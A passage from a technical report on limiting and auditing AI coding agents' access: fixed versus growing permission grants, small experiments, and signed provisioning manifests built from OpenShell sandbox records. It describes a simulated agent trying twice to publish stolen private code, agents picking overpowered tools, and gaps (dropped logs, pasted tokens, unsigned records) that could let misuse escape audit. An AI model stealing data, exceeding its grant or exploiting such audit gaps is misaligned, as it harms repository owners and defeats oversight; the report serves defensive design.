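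The fixed ceiling stopped the theft. When the agent tried to publish the code through a pull request, the ceiling blocked it because the session already contained untrusted input and private data. The agent tried again after losing access to the eight repositories, and the ceiling blocked it again because the session still counted as containing private data. The budget did not stop the theft because it only limited reading to between 11 and 18 minutes for each repository, which is ample time to copy one. A fixed grant for summarising issues would not have included any private repositories.

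Parkinson and colleagues produced this example with a short simulation, chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, and say it is not an empirical result. Real agents may ignore the prices, or save budget by leaving work unfinished. The ceiling also depends on correct labels, because it would not catch a tool that someone has wrongly marked as having no external channel.

### Fixed grants or growing ones

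A fixed grant is easier to check because a reviewer can read everything the agent will be allowed to do before it starts. The main drawback is that it can block work, and both experiments suggest that this happens often. Noyan's system failed to grant a needed permission in more than a fifth of tasks, and PORTICO's narrow starting grants stopped most of the tasks in its second set.

When blocked agents ask for approval, people may stop reading the requests. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those commands were no doubt harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves nearly everything gets little practice at spotting a request that should be refused. If a cloud agent is running unattended, its owner may also be asleep when it asks. In the elastic example, an unanswered request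 expires after 30 minutes.

Permissions that expand during a task suit work whose needs emerge gradually, such as tracing a fault through several services. But even if each request looks reasonable on its own, the agent can end up with both private data and a way to send it out. Agents also can't be relied on to choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough. In tests by Yang and colleagues, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

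The two approaches can work together if a person sets the outer limit and the agent's access grows and shrinks within it. Predictable requests can then be handled by rules, and unusual ones by a person. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) recommends a similar division for data access, in which software acts on its confident predictions of what users would allow and asks them about the rest. It also found that users became much less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake.

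For the example task, a fixed grant seems better. The team can identify the package and the database once from the project's files and include them in a template for that repository, and the agent then needs no other access. Letting permissions grow during a task would be worth the trouble for tasks that regularly cross into other repositories. The limits should then cover combinations of access as well as individual permissions, and the extra access should end automatically.

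### Tests on real repositories

Noyan's experiment predicted permissions for invented requests that no agent carried out. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet built their system. Of the three designs, only PORTICO has been tested on real repositories, and those tests were small.

Santos-Grueiro wrote 14 contracts for fixed versions of eight Python projects, including Flask, Requests and Jinja. In one Flask run, the agent edited the file that handles sessions, was allowed to read a related file and was refused access to the project's packaging settings. Qwen3-Coder attempted each contract once under each of six arrangements, with full access at one end and PORTICO at the other. It completed all 14 under every arrangement without a violation, so the test showed that PORTICO can work with real project layouts but not that it made the agent safer.

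In further runs with other model setups, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while a version that kept its access for the whole task completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to renew it, and some models didn't request it again. The agent stayed within its contract in every run.

Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts took to write or whether two people would write the same one. The effort of writing them could decide whether a team uses such a system, especially for short tasks. PORTICO also hasn't been tested with databases, which the hardest part of the example task requires.

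## Provisioning manifests: recording what each run was given

A provisioning manifest is a machine-readable record of the repositories, credentials, network access and image that an agent received for one run. It lets a team check what the run received after the sandbox is gone and its tokens have expired. For example, an auditor might ask in March about a pull request from December. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox software, is a good place to start because its users declare most of this access explicitly.

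### Declaring access in OpenShell

An OpenShell installation has a gateway, which stores credentials and creates sandboxes. A supervisor, which runs separately from the agent's programs, enforces the network rules. A developer could start the example task like this, with invented names:

```bash
openshell sandbox create \
  --provider billing-github --provider billing-npm \
  --policy ./billing-tests.yaml \
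  --label run=7f3a -- claude
```

Each `--provider` option attaches one stored credential. OpenShell's proxy, a credential broker, supplies the real value only to the hosts listed for that credential. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that OpenShell's credential listings include names and expiry times but never values, so a script can safely copy them into a manifest. The listings don't include what a token permits. According to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, OpenShell does not look up a token's scope, so the scope has to come from the token's issuer.

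NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* says OpenShell locks the policy file's rules for file access and the agent's user account when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can replace the network rules during the run. Each new version has its own revision and hash.

The command and the file together still don't record all of a run's access. In March, NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces least-privilege credential scoping* (2026) stated that nobody could add credentials to a running sandbox. That is now true only of the older way of attaching them, because Providers v2 lets an operator attach and detach credentials during a run. Attached credentials can also add their own network rules, which OpenShell combines with the policy file, and an administrator's global policy overrides both.

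Credentials passed with the `--env` option never appear in the provider list, but they go directly into the sandbox, where every process can read them. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the user stores a GitHub token as a provider, then pastes it into the conversation when Claude asks for it. A manifest copied from the provider list would wrongly list that token as hidden from the agent.

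NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes* says that deleting a sandbox "purges injected credentials". This removes them from the sandbox, but the gateway still has its stored copy, and GitHub will accept a GitHub token until it expires or someone revokes it. A manifest therefore needs to record when the token was revoked as well as when the sandbox was deleted.

### What OpenShell logs, and for how long

The supervisor logs each connection it allows or refuses, along with the program, destination and rule that applied. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* also lists process launches, SSH sessions and policy changes as logged events. The entry for a policy change includes the new policy's hash, which an auditor can match to a saved copy. With NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, the gateway can also record which user created a sandbox, changed its settings or ran a command in it, but these records omit the contents of the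 request.

Most sandbox logs disappear unless someone collects them. According to NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*, the gateway holds up to 2,000 recent lines per sandbox in memory and loses them when it restarts or the sandbox is deleted. The supervisor also writes daily files, but it keeps only the latest three of each type. With Docker, Podman or Kubernetes, those files are in temporary storage that is deleted with the supervisor's container or pod. Deleting the sandbox to purge its credentials can therefore destroy the evidence of how the agent used them.

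A team can send full event records to an outside store, but this takes extra configuration, according to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*. The team should turn on the export for all sandboxes before the run, because a running sandbox checks for changed settings only every ten seconds by default, and a late change would miss the start of the run. Even then, OpenShell drops events when its queue is full to avoid holding up the agent's traffic.

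NVIDIA's promotional page *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026) advertises a "complete decision log" that users can retrieve after a run. Auditors should instead go by NVIDIA's documentation, which says that neither the files nor the gateway's log guarantees a complete audit history.

An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* described log files stored inside the sandbox, where users opened a shell to read them. The logs are now in a separate filesystem that commands in the sandbox can't reach, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to tamper with evidence about itself.

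Docker's sandboxes can also log every policy decision, including who triggered it and which rule matched. According to Docker's *Audit logging*, this is available only to organisations that pay for Docker's governance product and enforce a central policy. The records stay on the machine that produced them, often a developer's laptop, so the organisation has to collect them itself.

### A manifest for the example task

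OpenShell supplies many of the facts a manifest needs, but a team has to assemble them, ideally in the launcher (the script or service that requests the credentials and starts the sandbox). The manifest below uses invented values and shortened hashes.

```json
{
  "run_id": "7f3a",
  "task": {
    "issue": "billing-service#482",
    "text_hash": "sha256:5b1e...",
    "requester": "maria",
    "requested": "2026-12-07T09:02Z"
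  },
  "approval": {
    "approver": "jonas",
    "approved": "2026-12-07T09:05Z",
    "grant_template": "billing-tests, version 3"
  },
  "code": {
    "repository": "example/billing-service",
    "start_commit": "9e41b7c...",
    "branch": "agent/7f3a"
  },
  "credentials": [
    {
      "id": "github-7f3a",
      "scope": "billing-service: write contents and pull requests",
      "delivery": "proxy",
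      "issued": "2026-12-07T09:06Z",
      "expires": "2026-12-07T10:06Z",
      "revoked": "2026-12-07T09:42Z"
    },
    {
      "id": "npm-read-14",
      "scope": "package ledger-client: download",
      "delivery": "proxy",
      "issued": "2026-12-01T08:00Z",
      "expires": "2026-12-31T08:00Z",
      "revoked": null
    },
    {
      "id": "testdb_7f3a",
      "scope": "test database: read",
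      "delivery": "environment variable",
      "issued": "2026-12-07T09:06Z",
      "expires": "2026-12-07T13:06Z",
      "revoked": "2026-12-07T09:42Z"
    },
    {
      "id": "model-api-3",
      "scope": "language model requests",
      "delivery": "proxy",
      "issued": "2026-11-02T10:00Z",
      "expires": "2027-02-02T10:00Z",
      "revoked": null
    }
  ],
  "network": {
    "policy_hash": "41aa...",
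    "allowed": [
      "github.com:443 (billing-service only)",
      "api.github.com:443 (billing-service only)",
      "npm.example.com:443 (downloads only)",
      "testdb.example.com:5432 (not inspected)",
      "api.anthropic.com:443"
    ]
  },
  "image": {
    "name": "agent-base:stable",
    "digest": "sha256:d2c8...",
    "image_id": "sha256:77b0...",
    "scrub": {
      "checked": "2026-12-06T22:10Z",
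      "exact_search": "2 values, 0 matches",
      "scanners": "Gitleaks and TruffleHog, 0 findings"
    }
  },
  "observed": {
    "recorded": "2026-12-07T09:08Z",
    "sandbox_id": "3c9f...",
    "image_id": "sha256:77b0...",
    "policy_hash": "41aa...",
    "secret_names": ["GITHUB_TOKEN", "NPM_TOKEN",
                     "PGPASSWORD", "ANTHROPIC_API_KEY"]
  },
  "sandbox_deleted": "2026-12-07T09:41Z"
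}
```

| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| `run_id` | Connects the manifest to the sandbox's label, the branch and other logs |
| `task` | Gives the purpose of the access; the hash exposes later edits to the issue |
| `requester` and `approver` | Let an auditor check whether one person both requested and approved the access |
| `repository` and `start_commit` | Identify the exact files, including instruction files, that the agent started with |
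| `branch` | Identifies where the agent should have pushed its work |
| `id`, `scope` and `expires` | Identify each credential, what it allowed and when it would have stopped working by itself |
| `delivery` | Indicates whether the agent could read the credential and copy it |
| `network` | Lists the places where code or data could have gone |
| `image` | Identifies the disk by hash, because a name like `stable` can refer to a different image next week |
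| `scrub` | Records which checks the image passed, and therefore what they could have missed |
| `issued` and `revoked` | Set the period in which a stolen copy would have worked |
| `observed` | Records what the launcher found in the running sandbox |

The manifest lists credentials by identifier so that people can read and share it without gaining access. TanStack's *Provisioning (Advanced)* describes the same approach for configuration. A developer's workspace definition refers to secrets by name, and TanStack's software looks up the values only when it prepares the live sandbox, so the definition is safe to store and hash. Hashing the secret itself is riskier. A hash of a long random token doesn't reveal the token, but anyone with the hash of a weak password such as `summer2026` could find the password by guessing.

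The package token's `revoked` field is `null` because the token is a standing credential that other runs also use. An explicit `null` is better than a missing field, which could mean either that nobody revoked the token or that nobody recorded the revocation.

Like the other brokers, OpenShell's proxy can't supply the database password, so the password goes in through `--env` and won't be in the provider list. The launcher itself has to add a manifest entry for the password, which is the credential the agent can most easily copy.

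The launcher should save the full network policy and treat the readable list as a convenience, because network rules are easy to summarise wrongly. For example, NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial uses a classic token and relies on the policy to limit the agent to one repository, but the sample policy also allows GraphQL requests without restricting them to that repository. A manifest that summarised this policy as "one repository only" would be false. If someone changes the policy during the run, the launcher should add the new version and its start time and keep the old entry.

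### What someone approved, what was present and what the agent used

An auditor who asks about a run's access may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone approve? | The approval, the grant and the policy file | Access that someone added later or outside the process |
| What was actually present? | A record made from the running sandbox | Secrets in files, and changes after the record |
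| What did the agent use? | Logs from GitHub, the registry and the database | Actions that a service doesn't log |

The first two can differ without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a Cursor user deleted a key in the settings, but new agents still received it. NVIDIA documents a smaller gap in NemoClaw, its software for setting up agents in OpenShell. NemoClaw checks credential profiles before it creates a sandbox and warns if one changes in the meantime, but NVIDIA says NemoClaw cannot determine which version OpenShell used, so an operator has to inspect the profile by hand.

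The launcher can record what is present before the agent starts. OpenShell keeps a sandbox running after its first command ends, so the launcher can create one with a harmless command, inspect it and then start Claude. It should query OpenShell for the combined policy and the attached providers, then list the names of the environment variables without their values. A list of names won't reveal a password in a settings file, so the launcher should also search the cloned repository for the values it supplied.

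OpenShell's event records include the image's fixed ID when it runs with Docker or Podman. With Kubernetes they omit it, so the launcher has to get the ID from Kubernetes. An image's ID and its digest in a registry can be different hashes of the same image, which is why the manifest above includes both.

Service logs have to contain something that identifies the run. The launcher can create a database user called `testdb_7f3a`, which will appear in the database's connection log if connection logging is on. For GitHub, it can put the run's identifier in the branch name. Package downloads are harder to trace because every run uses the same token. An auditor would have to match download times to run times, and couldn't tell overlapping runs apart.

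OpenShell gives each web request it inspects an identifier that links the related log entries. NVIDIA calls this identifier "a join key, not proof of identity, authorization or downstream execution". OpenShell doesn't inspect the database connection, so that connection has no such identifier and the username remains the best link.

To join the evidence, an auditor starts with run `7f3a`, looks up its sandbox ID and collects OpenShell's events for that sandbox. The auditor then searches each service's log for the credential identifiers, and also for activity that no listed credential explains. The result might look like this:

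| Entry in a service's log | Approved? | Present? | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| `github-7f3a` pushed to `agent/7f3a` at 09:38 | Yes | Yes | The push was within the grant |
| `npm-read-14` downloaded `ledger-client` at 09:10 | Yes | Yes | Probably this run, if no other was active |
| `testdb_7f3a` logged in at 11:20 | Only until 09:42 | Yes | The revocation failed and someone may have copied the password |
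| Maria's personal token pushed to `payments` at 09:31 | No | Not listed | Maria pushed the code herself, or the agent had her token |

The last entry is the hardest to interpret, but OpenShell's log should show whether the sandbox contacted GitHub at 09:31. If Maria had pasted her token into the conversation, as in NVIDIA's tutorial, the manifest would not list it, and the push in GitHub's log might be the first sign of the token.

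The comparison can also show excess access. If similar runs go months without opening a pull request because another service does it, the team can remove the permission to open pull requests from the template.

### Signing the record

Anyone who can edit a manifest stored as plain JSON can change the approver's name after an incident. A digital signature makes such a change detectable, because the signature no longer matches the edited file.

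The in-toto attestation is a common format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies a subject by its hash and contains claims about it, called the "predicate". A separate field gives the predicate's type. The page for *Agent Manifest SDK* on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, shows an example. The subject is the package file with its SHA-256 hash, and the claims include the commit and the GitHub workflow that published it. Someone who downloads the file can check where it came from, but the attestation doesn't show that the code is safe.

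SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, defines a predicate called provenance, which records how a build produced a file and from which sources. Provenance suits the image in the example because it can link the image's digest to the Dockerfile and commit it was built from. It doesn't describe what access a run had, so the manifest would need its own predicate. The manifest's subject could be the commit that the agent pushed, so that someone who finds suspicious code could trace it to the manifest.

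Signing used to require a long-lived private key that somebody had to protect. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this for "agent cards", documents in which agents describe themselves to other agents:

1. A GitHub workflow obtains an identity token, much like Cursor's.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes.
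3. The workflow signs the card, along with SLSA provenance that names the repository, commit and workflow.
4. Sigstore adds the signature, certificate and provenance to a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
5. The workflow discards the private key.

A launcher could sign manifests in the same way. Because manifests name private repositories and staff, a company should use a private log or publish only a hash.

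Neither the agent nor any program in its sandbox should be able to sign manifests, because an attacker who took over the run could then forge its manifest. SLSA's third build level similarly requires that user-defined build steps have no access to the signing secret. The developer who requested the task shouldn't hold the key either. The launcher is the natural signer, since it knows which credentials it issued, but its administrators could still falsify records. Sending each signature immediately to a log that another team controls would make it hard for those administrators to replace a manifest later.

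The launcher should sign two records, because the revocation times aren't available when the run starts. It can sign a record of the approval and the issued credentials before the agent starts, then a second record with the revocation times after the clean-up. If the second record contains the hash of the first, nobody can rewrite the approval to fit what the agent did without being detected.

### Why a valid signature can cover an incomplete record

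A signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since. If the launcher had no record of the pasted GitHub token, it will sign a manifest that omits the token, and the signature will be valid. A log with dropped events can also have a valid signature.

A run may also have no manifest. Red Hat's software can reject a card whose signature fails, but it accepts cards that were never signed so that teams can adopt signing gradually. This is reasonable during a transition, but until the transition ends, an attacker may be able to avoid the check by leaving out the signature. To find missing manifests, the team should compare the manifests' run identifiers with a list from another source, such as the gateway's records of created sandboxes, and find out why any sandbox lacks a manifest.

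*Agent Manifest SDK*, an early test release, signs hashes of ten things that define an agent, including its instructions, model, tools, container and human approvals. The manifest describes an agent at deployment, and the sample manifest is valid for 90 days. The ten items do not include credentials with their scope and expiry, so the manifest would need additions to describe what one run received.

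### What GitHub already records for Copilot

Copilot customers get part of this record without building anything. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the agent's commits and the developer who requested the work as co-author. GitHub also signs the commits, so they appear as "Verified", and links to the session log in each commit message. Administrators can also see audit events.

A reviewer who finds a suspicious line of code can therefore trace the commit to the person who started the task and to what the agent did. For many teams, these records are more useful than a manifest because nobody has to remember to create them. However, the signature on a commit covers the code and its author, and GitHub's summary of the records doesn't mention an inventory of the session's secrets, firewall rules and image.

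A team could fill some of the gap with a setup step that saves the names of the available secrets and the versions of the installed tools. The team should save the firewall settings and the list of Agents secrets at the same time, because an administrator may change them before anyone investigates. It may need to copy the session log too, since the link in an old commit is useful only while GitHub keeps the log.

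GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, who may have set it up months before the run. A manifest should record that person as the creator and the event that started the run as the trigger, and should not present either as approval of that run.

### Which controls a manifest could support

Three controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, are relevant to manifests: least privilege (AC-6), the content of audit records (AU-3) and the protection of audit information (AU-9). The scopes listed in a manifest could help demonstrate least privilege. AU-3 requires audit records to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved, so it fits the service logs better than the manifest. Signing the manifest supports AU-9 only partly, because a signature doesn't stop someone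 from deleting the record.

SOC 2, a common audit of service companies, includes a criterion for granting and removing access with least privilege in mind (CC6.3). The approval, scope and revocation times recorded in a manifest are directly relevant to it. Auditors often test a sample, so they would need a trustworthy list of all runs to choose from. Manifests alone can't provide that list, because any run without a manifest would be missing from it.

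Neither NIST's catalogue nor the SOC 2 criteria require a provisioning manifest. *Agent Manifest SDK* links its signed approvals to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but that article concerns human oversight of high-risk AI systems and doesn't call for signed manifests. NVIDIA promotes OpenShell's logs for compliance and suggests keeping policy files under version control. This is good advice, but the policy files record only what someone approved.

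There seems to be no published study of provisioning manifests as audit evidence. NVIDIA and Red Hat explain how their software makes its records but report no trials with auditors, so the benefits described here are inferred from how the software is designed. A useful experiment would give auditors the manifests and logs from real runs, some with a credential deliberately left out, and measure how many of the omissions they found.
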